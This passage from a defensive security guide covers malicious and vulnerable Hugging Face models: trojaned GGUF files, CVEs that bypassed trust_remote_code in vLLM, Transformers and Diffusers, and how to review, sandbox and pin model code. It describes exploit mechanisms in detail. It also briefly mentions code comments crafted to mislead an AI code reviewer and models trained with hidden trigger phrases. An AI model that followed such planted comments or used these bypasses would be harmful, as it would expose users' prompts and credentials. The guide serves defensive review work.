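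In other cases, the attack can change without any update to the repository. The script in the fake Privacy Filter fetched its command from a public text-sharing website, where the attacker could replace it. Pinning the repository to a commit would have frozen the script but not the command it downloaded. Reviewers therefore need to either fully explain code that fetches and runs more code or reject it, even if its commit hash has not changed for a long time.

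Removing a repository doesn't delete copies that have already been downloaded or posted elsewhere. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five GGUF repositories, but KIberblick found one of the models still available on Ollama, another popular source of models for home computers. The file's hash matched that of the malicious original. A copy of the most popular fake Qwen2 model also stayed online under another account after Hugging Face blocked the original. Companies that keep their own store of approved models need a way to find and withdraw a file by its hash, because its name may have changed.

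### How common malicious models are

Malspark's five repositories are about one in every 650,000 on Hugging Face. That rate is very low, but it covers one kind of attack on one day. The scan examined chat templates and looked for hidden data in GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, which makes the rate among those about one in 45,000. The scan would presumably have missed a malicious `modeling_` file with an ordinary chat template, as well as any repository that the hub had already removed, such as the two that JFrog found two days earlier.

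The reports from 2026 add more cases:

| Campaign | Malicious repositories | Reported downloads | Evidence of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 pickle model, March | 1 | 108 | Unknown |
| Fake Privacy Filter and related repositories, April–May | 7 | About 244,000 for the main one | Unknown |
| Fake small Qwen2 models, September–October | 31 | Over 32,000 | About $5,000 in cryptocurrency; nine machines seen mining |
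| ARTEX credential stealers, November | 2 | Not reported | Only the attacker's own machine |
| GGUF models, November | 5 | 2,428 | Unknown |

That makes 46 repositories, still a tiny share of more than three million. For someone considering a model with custom code, a more useful comparison is with the 36,697 such repositories that Siddiq and colleagues counted in January. The fake small Qwen2 models and the ARTEX models total 33, or about one for every 1,100. This figure is rough because it compares cases from several months with a count from one, and most of the 33 were online only briefly. It also leaves out any malicious models that nobody has found. Even so, it suggests that malicious models are much more common among repositories with custom code than on the hub as a whole, as one would expect if attackers favor the kinds of models that will run their code.

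The download figures are much less useful. The fake Privacy Filter gained 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer thinks that number was almost certainly inflated to make it look legitimate. Even when downloads are genuine, people often never run the files. Malspark counts 2,428 downloads as more than 2,400 victims in its report's headline, but says in the text that downloads are not people. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that loading the files was harmless in itself, because somebody also had to run the command or give an agent permission to run it.

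Pluto's report has the best evidence of actual harm, because cryptocurrency payments leave a public record. The attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, or roughly 15 cents per download. The attacker would probably have earned far more if most of the downloads had led to a powerful server mining for weeks, so the campaign probably reached many fewer servers than the download count suggests. But it did reach real servers. The researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

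Reports also use "malicious repository" for different things. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, December 2026) describes pages that tried to lure players of games such as Roblox into downloading password-stealing software. Those pages aren't models that anyone would load into an inference server, and adding them to the total would make the hub look hundreds of times more dangerous to the engineer than the known cases suggest.

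The engineer also isn't choosing a repository at random. Every attacker in the table used an account with no established reputation, and most relied on people not checking who had published the model. If A and B come from publishers with a long record, and the engineer reached them through the publishers' own websites, the chance of one of these attacks is probably well below one in 1,100. The remaining risk comes from a stolen account, a re-registered name or a bad update, and there are too few public cases to estimate it.

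The past rate may also be a poor predictor of next year's. The attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models replaced them within days of their removal, and ARTEX needed five hours to produce a second model that drew no warning. Such attempts take little effort, but one that succeeded against the example service could expose every prompt that colleagues type into it.

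## When refusing custom code has not stopped it

Libraries have sometimes run or saved a model publisher's Python code without the user's permission, which users expect `trust_remote_code=False` to prevent. Of nine such flaws made public between December 2025 and September 2026, eight let a publisher run code on the user's machine, and the ninth only saved the code to disk. The flaws were in Transformers, vLLM and Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio.

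The setting is a value that one function hands to the next until some line of code checks it. In Diffusers, the check looked like this:

```python
if load_pipe_from_hub and not trust_remote_code:
    raise ValueError(...)
```

`load_pipe_from_hub` is true if the library has found custom code in the repository. If the user hasn't allowed custom code, loading then stops with an error. Python doesn't enforce this setting, so if the program reaches an import by a route that lacks the check, the file runs. Developers therefore have to put a check on every route to an import, pass it the user's actual choice, and do the same for each feature they add later. A firewall or a restricted user account doesn't depend on these checks, because it applies to everything the process does.

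### `auto_map` entries that vLLM followed without permission

The auto classes in Transformers check whether custom code is allowed. A separate function, `get_class_from_dynamic_module`, then fetches the code file and runs it. A program that calls this function directly skips the check, as vLLM did in two places.

The first flaw, CVE-2025-66448, was in the configuration class for an NVIDIA model that handles images as well as text. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes it in *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config* (2026). According to OSV, the class looked for an `auto_map` in the nested configuration for the model's image part. It split the entry at the two hyphens, passed the pieces to the Transformers function and created an object from whatever class came back. It did this even when the setting for custom code was explicitly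 `False`.

An attacker could copy the example model's arrangement by publishing a harmless-looking repository whose nested entry referred to a second, malicious one. The victim probably didn't have to be looking for NVIDIA's model, since publishers write the model type in `config.json` themselves and could presumably enter this one for any model. OSV has no record of when the flaw began, so it lists every vLLM release before the fix in 0.11.1. NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail* dates the public record to 1 December 2025.

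The second flaw, CVE-2026-22807, was not limited to one type of model. While vLLM was working out which class to use, it went through the `auto_map` entries in the configuration and fetched the classes without checking whether the setting allowed custom code. OSV's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* (2026) reports that the code ran while the server was starting, so the attacker needed no access to the service. The attack also worked with a model in a local folder. Versions 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 had the flaw, and 0.14.0 fixed it.

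### A hard-coded `True`

In the third vLLM flaw, developers had written `trust_remote_code=True` directly into two model files, so the user's choice never reached the check. OSV's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files Enables RCE* (2026), which records it as GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59 and CVE-2026-27893, quotes both lines. One loaded the image part of NVIDIA's Nemotron VL models:

```python
AutoModel.from_config(config.vision_config, trust_remote_code=True)
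```

The other loaded the image processor for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developers may have added `True` because these components wouldn't load without custom code. The advisory's remedy is to pass on the user's own setting and stop with a clear error if a component needs code the user hasn't allowed.

The flaw affected versions 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 and was fixed in 0.18.0, in March 2026. It has a second CVE number, CVE-2026-4944, so a scanner may list it twice. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* describes it as an incomplete fix for the two earlier flaws, although those fixes worked on the routes they covered. An engineer who upgraded to 0.11.1 in December would still have been exposed to the second flaw until upgrading to 0.14.0, and to the third until upgrading to 0.18.0.

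Searching the installed packages for `trust_remote_code=True` would have found both lines, probably among many harmless examples in comments and documentation. The problem would not have shown up in a search of the company's own start-up commands for `--trust-remote-code`.

### Attention kernels named in a configuration file

The most serious Transformers flaw involved attention kernels, and it needed no `auto_map` entry or Python file in the model's repository. Attention is the part of a language model that works out which other words matter for the one it is processing. A kernel is a small program that does one calculation quickly, usually on a graphics card. Since version 4.50.0, released in March 2025, Transformers has been able to download kernels from the hub as Python packages.

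Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains how a publisher could trigger such a download. When Transformers read `config.json`, it handled a few known entries and then copied all the others onto the configuration object, whatever their names. One of the object's attributes, `_attn_implementation_internal`, determines which version of attention the model uses. The underscore at the start tells programmers that it is for internal use, but nothing prevented a publisher from setting it in the file:

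```json
"_attn_implementation_internal": "research-lab-2025/optimized-attn-kernel"
```

If the value had the form `account/repository`, Transformers treated it as a kernel on the hub. It downloaded and imported the package, which ran the package's `__init__.py`. The kernel loader did not check `trust_remote_code`. In Pluto's demonstration, the malicious package included placeholder functions with the names that Transformers expected, so the model finished loading without an error.

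Hugging Face's developers had evidently seen some of the danger. The library removed the internal entry when it saved a configuration, and replaced the public version of the entry with the caller's choice when it read one. Neither precaution removed or replaced an internal entry in a file that someone else had written.

Sources disagree about which versions of `transformers` had CVE-2026-4372. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists all versions before 5.3.0. Pluto lists 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines with the optional `kernels` package. Pluto's range is more convincing because Pluto identifies the August 2025 change that introduced the flaw. The package requirement offers limited protection, since `pip install transformers[all]` includes `kernels` and servers with graphics cards often have it.

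Since version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, Transformers has ignored `_attn_implementation_internal` and one similar entry when it reads a configuration. It also now requires `trust_remote_code=True` for any kernel outside Hugging Face's own `kernels-community` account. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted entries to a list of forbidden ones, because a forbidden list works only if developers anticipate every dangerous name. The kernel requirement therefore matters more, because it should stop an outside kernel even if someone finds another way to request it.

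The release notes listed a security vulnerability among routine kernel fixes, without a CVE number or severity. The CVE record appeared 81 days later, on 24 May, and many users were slow to update.

Pluto compares the flaw to CVE-2025-32434, published in April 2025, in which a crafted weights file could run code even when loaded in PyTorch's restricted mode. In both cases, the library ran untrusted code even though the user had chosen the documented safe option.

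### Permission taken from the model's own configuration

Transformers 5.3.0 did not fix CVE-2026-5241, which affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. LightGlue's configuration class loads a second configuration for one of the model's parts. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) explains that the class took `trust_remote_code` for this second load from the downloaded `config.json`. A publisher could therefore write `true` in that file and permit custom code on the user's behalf. The check enforced the user's `False` only for the outer call, not for the nested one.

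GitLab's description mentions only version 5.2.0, but its list of affected versions covers everything before 5.5.0, the release with the fix. That range is presumably too wide, because releases from before Transformers included LightGlue can't have this flaw. It is still sensible for a scanner to use, since those older releases have other problems.

A flaw in an image model can matter even though the example service handles only text, because the configuration in a repository labelled as a chat model could direct the library to LightGlue. The engineer should compare the model type in `config.json` with what the publisher says the model is.

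### Diffusers checked one set of files and loaded another

In Diffusers, a pipeline connects the parts of an image generator, and a repository can supply a custom one as a Python file. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes three flaws that let such a file run without permission. Zaban and Shani, from the security company Zafran, reported two of the flaws to Hugging Face in March 2026 and published their account in July. A GitHub user called Vancir reported the other, which has three variants.

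All three flaws had the same cause. The check was in the function that downloads a model, but a later function used the files on disk to determine again whether there was custom code to load. If the later function found code that the first had missed, nothing stopped the import.

CVE-2026-44827 arose from how Diffusers handled a missing pipeline name. When the user didn't ask for a custom pipeline, the variable for its name contained `None`, Python's word for no value. The download function skipped the check in that case. A later function added `.py` to this value and looked for a file with that name, so if a repository contained a file called `None.py`, every ordinary load imported it. The file could define a working pipeline with the standard name, so that the configuration looked normal and the model produced images as usual. GCVE's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline`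 and local custom components* (2026) reports that the attack also worked from a local folder.

In CVE-2026-45804, Diffusers downloaded and checked the configuration, then downloaded the rest of the repository in a separate request. By default, each request fetched the latest version, so a publisher who changed the repository between the two could add code after the check. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, while OSV's *Diffusers* (2026) gives about 0.5.

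An attacker couldn't target a particular user this way, but could compromise a few users of a popular model. If a repository had 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, and the gap were 0.3 seconds, each malicious change would affect 0.035 downloads on average, so the attacker would need about 29 attempts per victim. Anyone who started a download between the change and its reversal would get the usual error about custom code, which makes a long campaign hard to hide. Requesting a fixed commit prevents the attack, because both requests then return the same files.

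The three variants of CVE-2026-44513 also avoided the check in the download function:

- The user loaded a model from one repository and a custom pipeline from another. Diffusers looked for the pipeline file in the first repository, didn't find it, and ran the file from the second.
- The user loaded a model from a local folder and a custom pipeline from the hub. Diffusers never called the download function, so it never checked.
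- The user loaded a local folder whose configuration referred to custom component files. Diffusers skipped the check here too, and this variant needed no custom pipeline argument.

Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed all three CVEs by moving the check. According to OSV's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026), the check is now in the function that every load of custom code passes through, whether the file comes from the hub or a local disk. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026, and Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, to 1 May. A text-only chat service doesn't need Diffusers, so the engineer can leave it out of the image.

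Zaban and Shani also found a timing flaw in Transformers that affects people who do allow custom code. Transformers records the commit of the configuration it has read, but some code paths don't use that commit when they fetch the Python file, so they may run a newer version with only the usual warning. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, but Zaban and Shani don't name a version that fixes it.

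### Code saved to disk before consent

The mildest of the nine flaws, CVE-2026-80047, involves `custom_generate/generate.py`, an optional file of generation code in a model repository. Transformers copied this file into the module cache before checking whether the user had allowed custom code, so the file ended up on disk even if the user had refused.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and software makers publish flaws, released the first version of *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) on 1 September 2026. It listed Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected and included neither a fix nor a reply from Hugging Face. By 24 September, CERT/CC had changed the range to 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 and added that 5.17.0, released on 9 September, fixed the problem. The later range agrees with Hugging Face's account of the code. The function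 didn't exist before 4.52, and its developers reversed the order of the two steps in 4.57.0. Anyone who relied on the first version of the note might have thought 5.9.0 was safe.

Hugging Face confirmed the behaviour but replied that running the code still required consent. It rated the flaw Low, at 4.3 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had scored it 7.8 in the public record, and Hugging Face objected that such a score is for flaws that allow code execution. The objection seems right, since CERT/CC accepts in its own description that the library did not run a refused file.

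CERT/CC also warns that Transformers might later run a saved file during some other, permitted load. Hugging Face answers that the cache path includes the full commit hash of the source repository, so files from two repositories, or from two versions of one, can't be confused. It asked for a demonstration, but CERT/CC repeated the warning in its revised note without giving one. For models from the hub, Hugging Face has the better argument. A saved file could run if the user later approved the same repository at the same commit, but then the user would have approved that code.

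In versions 4.57.0 to 4.57.6, an ordinary `from_pretrained` call was enough to save the file. From 5.0.0, the user also had to request custom generation code. Deleting `~/.cache/huggingface/modules` removes any leftover copies and leaves the downloaded weights in place.

### What the setting is still good for

`trust_remote_code` is still worth leaving off, because that blocks the ordinary route for custom code, which attackers used in the fake small Qwen2 models and the ARTEX models. The published accounts of the nine flaws describe demonstrations but no confirmed attacks. Attacks may have gone unnoticed, since several of the flaws gave the victim no error or warning, but attackers have less need for an obscure flaw while many users turn the setting on.

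But `False` does not make an unknown model safe to load on a machine that holds passwords or can reach company systems. An organisation whose only rule is to keep the setting off relies on the developers of every loading library to put the check in the right place. For the flaws described here, the minimum versions are vLLM 0.18.0, Transformers 5.17.0 and Diffusers 0.38.0. A later version could still have a similar, undiscovered flaw. Pluto therefore recommends loading models in an isolated process, with no production credentials and no outbound network access, whatever the setting.

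### Which flaws need a connection to the hub

The example cluster can't reach the hub, so attackers can't exploit flaws there that require the library to fetch their code during loading. The dates in this table are those of the public records, and some fixes came out earlier.

| Flaw | Component | Fixed version | Made public | Needs the hub at load time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | vLLM, Nemotron configuration | 0.11.1 | 1 December 2025 | Yes |
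| CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM, choice of model class | 0.14.0 | 21 January 2026 | No |
| CVE-2026-27893, also CVE-2026-4944 | vLLM, Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5 files | 0.18.0 | 27 March 2026 | Probably not |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers, custom pipelines and components | 0.38.0 | 14 May 2026 | Two variants do, one doesn't |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers, `None.py` | 0.38.0 | 14 May 2026 | No |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers, two-step download | 0.38.0 | 20 May 2026 | Yes |
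| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers, attention kernels | 5.3.0 | 24 May 2026 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers, LightGlue | 5.5.0 | 3 June 2026 | Probably |
| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers, generation code | 5.17.0 | 1 September 2026 | Yes |

The two uncertain answers are inferences from how the code works. In the hard-coded vLLM flaw, the line for Kimi K2.5 loads the image processor from wherever the model is stored, which can be a local folder. In the LightGlue flaw, the class loads a second configuration by name, and an attacker would normally name a repository on the hub.

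A "yes" holds only if the malicious code isn't already on the machine. The library may be able to load code without a connection if somebody downloaded it earlier or a build step copied it into the image. For example, if the engineer fills a download cache on a connected laptop using a vulnerable version of Transformers, the attack can run there, and the malicious kernel can end up in the image. The machine that downloads and packages A and B therefore needs the fixed versions as much as the cluster does.

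Isolating a cluster doesn't protect it from flaws that work from local files. If a model folder contains malicious Python and the server has one of these flaws, the code will run even with the network cut off, though it couldn't send the prompts out.

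## Deciding whether to accept a model's code

If the engineer accepts B's code, that code will have access to every prompt that colleagues type. Reviewing it properly can take days, so it makes sense to look for an alternative first. The options, in the order worth trying, are to use a built-in version of the architecture, choose another model, convert the weights for a program that already supports the architecture, rewrite the code, or accept the publisher's code and keep a reviewed copy.

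### Alternatives to the publisher's code

A built-in class is the best outcome. The library's maintainers have reviewed it, fixes arrive with ordinary upgrades, and the engineer no longer needs B. To check for one, the engineer can look up the `model_type` from A's `config.json` in the lists of architectures that Transformers and vLLM support, then load A with `trust_remote_code=False`. A's weights may not fit the built-in class even if the model loads without errors, as with `jina-embeddings-v3`. With `output_loading_info=True`, Transformers also returns the names of any weights it couldn't find or didn't use, and the engineer needs to account for each one.

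If there is no built-in class, it's worth asking for one, because it would let the engineer drop B later. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 developer discussions about custom code and found repeated requests for built-in support. Hugging Face's contributor guide to adding a model now has a section on contributions by AI agents, which may speed up the process. But Nomic's model took almost 26 months to be added, so the service can't wait for a built-in class.

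Another model may do the job just as well. Fewer than 2% of Hugging Face repositories have custom code, so there will usually be other chat models of about the same size that load without it. Their answers will differ from A's, but the engineer could test whether they are good enough by putting a hundred typical questions to A and one of these models, then asking colleagues to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If A's publisher has a hosted demo, the engineer can do this without running B's code, as long as the questions aren't confidential. If colleagues have no clear preference, B's code isn't worth the risk.

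Users can also avoid the publisher's Python by converting the weights, usually to GGUF. People run GGUF files with llama.cpp, a C++ program whose developers write their own version of each architecture. Düzgün notes that C++ programs like this render chat templates in a restricted engine that doesn't run on Python. But conversion only helps if llama.cpp supports the architecture, because a GGUF file doesn't contain the code for it.

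The engineer should convert A's safetensors files rather than download somebody else's GGUF version, which could have a trojan appended to the end of the file. Düzgün found that antivirus engines missed a compressed trojan hidden this way. His open-source tool, gguf-radar, can rebuild a downloaded file without the hidden data and leave the weights unchanged. Conversion normally copies the chat template, so somebody still has to read it. A conversion script may also load the publisher's tokenizer with custom code enabled, so it should run in the same sandbox used to load a model for the first time.

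Rewriting the code makes most sense when the architecture is close to a built-in one. For example, if the publisher's class is a standard one with renamed weights and a single changed layer, a few dozen lines could replace a file of a thousand or more. For a new architecture, a rewrite takes longer than a review because it also requires reading all the original code, and it can introduce new mistakes.

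As a shortcut, some developers edit the publisher's files or patch the library until the model loads without the setting. Siddiq and colleagues warn that the resulting code is hard to maintain and may not be secure. Even merging several files into one can break things such as optional imports, circular imports and statements that run as soon as Python imports a file, according to a Hugging Face forum thread, *Interest in preprocessing utilities for multifile model uploads*.

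That leaves accepting B's code and vendoring it, which means copying the reviewed files into the company's own repository and loading them from there. The model behaves as its publisher intended, and nobody outside the company can change the code. But the company has to maintain it. It no longer gets the publisher's fixes automatically, and a Transformers upgrade may break the copied class. B's licence, which may differ from A's, also has to allow copying.

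### Checking that a replacement gives the same outputs

After a switch to a built-in class, a conversion or a rewrite, the model should still give the same outputs. Comparing generated text is a poor way to check this. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next token. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it can differ.

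A good way to check replacement code is to feed the same text to the original and the replacement and compare their logits at every position. The main measure is the largest value of |*zᵢ* − *zᵢ′*|, where *zᵢ* and *zᵢ′* are the scores that the original and the replacement give token *i*. In 32-bit arithmetic, two correct versions often agree to three or four decimal places. The common 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding errors can hide a real mistake. A 32-bit test of a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 28 gigabytes of memory for the weights, but it only has to run once.

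The choice of test texts matters as much as the arithmetic. The tests should include long prompts, because a mistake in how the code handles word order may appear only there. They should also include requests of different lengths processed together, because a padding mistake may appear only in that case. Unusual characters and other languages should be tested too. Token numbers and the text that the chat template produces should match exactly.

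Many people also compress weights when they convert them, for example to 4 bits each, and then the logits can't match. The engineer should test an uncompressed conversion first, so that compression doesn't hide a mistake in the architecture. The engineer can then measure the effect of compression by turning the logits into probabilities and calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the original's probability for token *i* and *qᵢ* is the compressed model's. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The acceptable value depends on the use, so a quality test on real questions is still necessary.

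All of these comparisons need outputs from the original, so an engineer has to run the publisher's code at least once, even if the service never will. The engineer should do this in the sandbox described below and save the logits as safetensors or plain text, because a pickle file could carry malicious code out of the sandbox.

### Reading the code

The review starts with a list of every file that can run. The engineer searches all the JSON files in A for `auto_map` and follows each entry, which leads to B. The list should also include `custom_generate/generate.py` if either repository has one. The engineer then follows the imports from file to file.

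Transformers follows imports too, but a reviewer shouldn't rely on its method. The Hugging Face source shows the library searches the text for lines such as `from .attention import X`. It misses `from . import attention`, modules whose names the code builds while running, and text files the code reads and executes. When the library checks for outside packages, it skips imports inside `try` blocks, although Python still attempts them when the file runs. So if loading stops with a list of missing packages, that list may be incomplete.

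Siddiq and colleagues used a more thorough tool to trace which functions can call which others, starting from the files that usually handle loading. It ruled out almost half of the Python files, but they accept that it may have missed some that do run, because it can't follow everything Python does at runtime. The engineer can guard against mistakes in the list by leaving Python files that aren't on it out of the vendored copy. If the model needs one of them, loading will normally fail with an import error instead of running unread code.

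Next come the imports and the top-level statements, which run before anything else. This short script prints the top-level statements that aren't imports, functions or classes. It reads the files without running them:

```python
import ast, pathlib
SKIP = (ast.Import, ast.ImportFrom, ast.FunctionDef, ast.ClassDef)
for path in pathlib.Path("B").rglob("*.py"):
    for node in ast.parse(path.read_text(encoding="utf-8")).body:
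        if not isinstance(node, SKIP):
            print(path, node.lineno, ast.unparse(node)[:100])
```

In typical modeling code, it prints little more than constants, docstrings and a line that sets up logging. It doesn't show decorators, default arguments or statements directly inside a class, which also run on import, so the engineer has to check those by eye. Most modeling code needs only PyTorch, Transformers and a few math packages. An unfamiliar package needs its own check, because importing it runs its code too.

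The engineer then searches for calls that reach outside the model:

| Kind of call | Names to search for | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network | `socket`, `requests`, `urllib`, `hf_hub_download`, `from_pretrained` | Downloading another part of the model |
| Processes | `subprocess`, `os.system`, `os.popen` | Finding out which graphics card the machine has |
| Files and secrets | `open`, `shutil`, `os.environ`, `/proc`, `torch.load` | Reading a vocabulary file or a setting |
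| Dynamic execution | `eval`, `exec`, `importlib`, `ctypes`, `cpp_extension` | Compiling a faster attention kernel |

Most matches will be harmless. For example, `model.eval()` only switches off behaviour that the model needs in training. Others deserve a closer look, such as `/proc/1/environ`. The ARTEX malware read this file to get the environment variables of a container's first process, according to ThreatRoundup. Even a harmless download is a problem for the example service, because it will fail on the cluster.

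An attacker can easily evade these searches, for instance by joining `"sys"` and `"tem"` to form a function's name. Ordinary modeling code has no reason to do this or to decode long strings of random-looking text. If the engineer can't explain a line after a reasonable effort, the safest choice is to reject the code.

The `forward` method needs the most careful reading because it handles every prompt. It should do arithmetic and return the result. Code that writes its input anywhere, checks the date or compares the input with a particular sequence of tokens needs a good explanation. But a publisher can train a model to behave badly when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and no review of the Python code would reveal that.

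### The first load

The engineer should first load the model in a virtual machine that can be deleted afterwards. A container offers weaker protection; the fake Qwen2 model could escape from one. The virtual machine should have no Hugging Face token, no company passwords and no folders shared with the engineer's laptop. The engineer copies in A, B and the necessary packages, then disconnects the network before loading anything.

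The engineer copies B's reviewed files into A's folder and deletes B's name and the two hyphens from each `auto_map` entry, so that the model can load without the hub. The test script should load the model and then generate answers to a range of prompts, because much of the code runs only during generation. The engineer should repeat the test with the inference server, since a class that works in Transformers may not work in vLLM.

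On Linux, a standard tool called strace can record what the program asks the operating system to do:

```
strace -f -o load.log -e trace=%network,%process,%file python load.py
```

The log can run to many thousands of lines, most of them about Python opening its own files. An easy way to cut it down is to run the same script on a model with a built-in architecture and compare the two logs. Attempts to connect to another machine, start a program or read files outside the model and package folders need an explanation.

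A clean log doesn't prove that the code is safe. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier research on malicious models that wait before acting or first check what kind of machine they are on. The engineer can set the clock forward and run the test again, but a trigger that nobody thinks to test can be found only by reading the code. Deleting the virtual machine afterwards also removes any files that the library saved but didn't run, as in the flaw CERT/CC reported.

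### What automated tools can find

Siddiq and colleagues ran four tools on the files that could run at load time. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for risky programming patterns, while YARA compares files with text and byte patterns from known malware and other files. These are the results for the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with custom code:

| Tool | Repositories with a finding | Most common finding | Share of all findings |
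|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statement | 78.16% (74,298) |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | NumPy used in PyTorch code | 42.29% (1,946) |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | Possible timing attack on a secret | 98.48% (34,132) |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | File format for 3D models | 82.54% (24,778) |

Most of these findings are trivial. An `assert` statement stops the program if an assumption is false, which poses little threat to the user. NumPy is an ordinary math library. The YARA matches for a 3D file format are almost certainly accidental, because the researchers were scanning language models and similar models.

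In a timing attack, someone works out a secret by measuring how long a program takes to compare it with a guess. Siddiq and colleagues see the CodeQL warnings as a sign of poor security habits, though they accept that many may not be exploitable. A simpler explanation is that security tools often treat a variable called "token" as a password, and language-model code often uses that name for units of text. The same confusion may account for many of Bandit's 10,097 warnings about hard-coded passwords.

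Bandit produced about 95,000 findings in 2,824 repositories, an average of about 34 per repository, of which 26 were `assert` statements. Running it with `--skip B101` removes those. Among the rest, Bandit flagged 3,803 downloads from Hugging Face as unsafe because the code didn't request a fixed version. Semgrep found 494 uses of `eval` and 1,557 of pickle. These warnings are good places for an engineer to start reading the code.

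YARA also found 1,260 matches for code that detects VirtualBox and 1,260 for code that detects QEMU. Both programs run virtual machines, and malware sometimes checks for them so that it can stay inactive in a sandbox. Siddiq and colleagues call such matches malicious code in their conclusion, but the more cautious statement in their results section, that the matches don't confirm malicious behaviour, is better supported.

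The researchers didn't test the tools on known malicious models, so these results don't show how well the tools catch them. Bandit found nothing in 92% of the repositories, but one of those could still contain a well-written credential stealer, which might use nothing more suspicious than an ordinary web request. A clean result is therefore not a reason to shorten the review.

### Hugging Face's own scans

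Pickle scanners, which Hugging Face also uses, are even less helpful for Python files. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the functions they import. This works fairly well because a pickle file has to import whatever it calls, so a dangerous name such as `exec` should appear in the list. The scanner can't read a Python file because it isn't made of pickle instructions. A list of imports would reveal much less anyway, since a Python file can define its own functions and may import a package such as `os` for many harmless reasons.

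According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub does run every file, including Python files, through a malware scanner at each commit, and it warns visitors if it finds an unsafe one. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. The scanner is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and Cisco provides an updated version that covers all public files, not only model files. Since October 2025, the hub has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that runs files through many antivirus engines.

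The more specialised scanners concentrate on weights. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page about JFrog says the company's scanner examines code inside model files. Another *Third-party scanner* page says Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, catches exploits in pickle files and in models for Keras, another machine-learning framework.

Antivirus programs mainly recognise malware that somebody has already reported, so new malicious Python code can easily pass. The hub's checks missed the fake small Qwen2 models and gave no warning about the second ARTEX model. Hugging Face tells users to take extra care with custom models despite the scans. A warning is therefore a good reason to stop, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the code is safe. The hub's verified badges and signed commits help to show who published something, but not whether anyone has checked it.

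Language models may be more useful for new code. VirusTotal is developing Code Insight, a tool that uses them to explain what a program does, and the engineer could use one to review B's files. The review may well catch something that a tired person misses. But a malicious publisher can write comments intended to mislead the reviewing model, so it should have no access to tools or secrets, and a person should still read the code.

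### The acceptance record

Suppose the engineer finds no good alternative and decides to accept B's code. A short record, kept beside the vendored files, tells colleagues what the reviewers approved and why. The details below are invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accept B's code under the conditions below |
| Date and reviewers | 4 December 2026; the engineer and Ines Hartmann, security team |
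| Weights | A, commit `7c1e5d0b9a42f6837e0d1c5b8a93f2e4d6071b3c`, safetensors only |
| Code | B, commit `e28b4f719d3c06a5f1b7e84c2d905a63bf17c8d0` |
| Licences | Apache 2.0 for both; allows copying and changes |
| Alternatives | Transformers 5.17.0, vLLM and llama.cpp lack the architecture. Colleagues preferred this model to the best alternative on 68 of 100 questions. A rewrite would have taken longer than the review. |
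| Files read in full | `configuration_b.py` (140 lines), `modeling_b.py` (1,310 lines), `attention_b.py` (420 lines), A's chat template |
| Files left out | `train.py` and `export.py`; no other file imports them |
| Outside packages | `torch`, `transformers`, `einops` |
| Unusual code | `attention_b.py` tries to download a faster attention kernel and uses PyTorch's own if that fails |
| Changes | Removed the download; deleted B's name from three `auto_map` entries |
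| Bandit | 31 findings: 29 `assert` statements, one padding token mistaken for a password, and the download |
| Hugging Face scans | No warnings for either repository |
| First load | Virtual machine without network or secrets; loaded and answered 50 prompts in Transformers and vLLM. The only connection attempt came from the download, and there was none after its removal. |
| Output check | Logits identical before and after the changes on all 50 prompts |
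| Conditions | No outbound network, no Hugging Face token, no other model in the same process |
| Review again if | Either commit or any reviewed file changes. After a library upgrade, repeat the first load and output check. |

The commit hashes matter most, because the approval means little if the service later loads a different version. The conditions are needed because two careful people can still miss something in 1,870 lines of Python. If they did, the code could still give colleagues bad answers, but it would have no token to steal and no network connection to send their prompts over.

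## Pinning the weights, the code and the packages

The reviewers approved A and B at two particular commits. The engineer keeps the service on those commits by pinning them, which means requesting each part by an identifier that its publisher can't reassign to another version. Adding one commit hash to the loading call, as is usually advised, pins the example model's weights but not its Python code, which can still change.

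### From a commit hash to the weights

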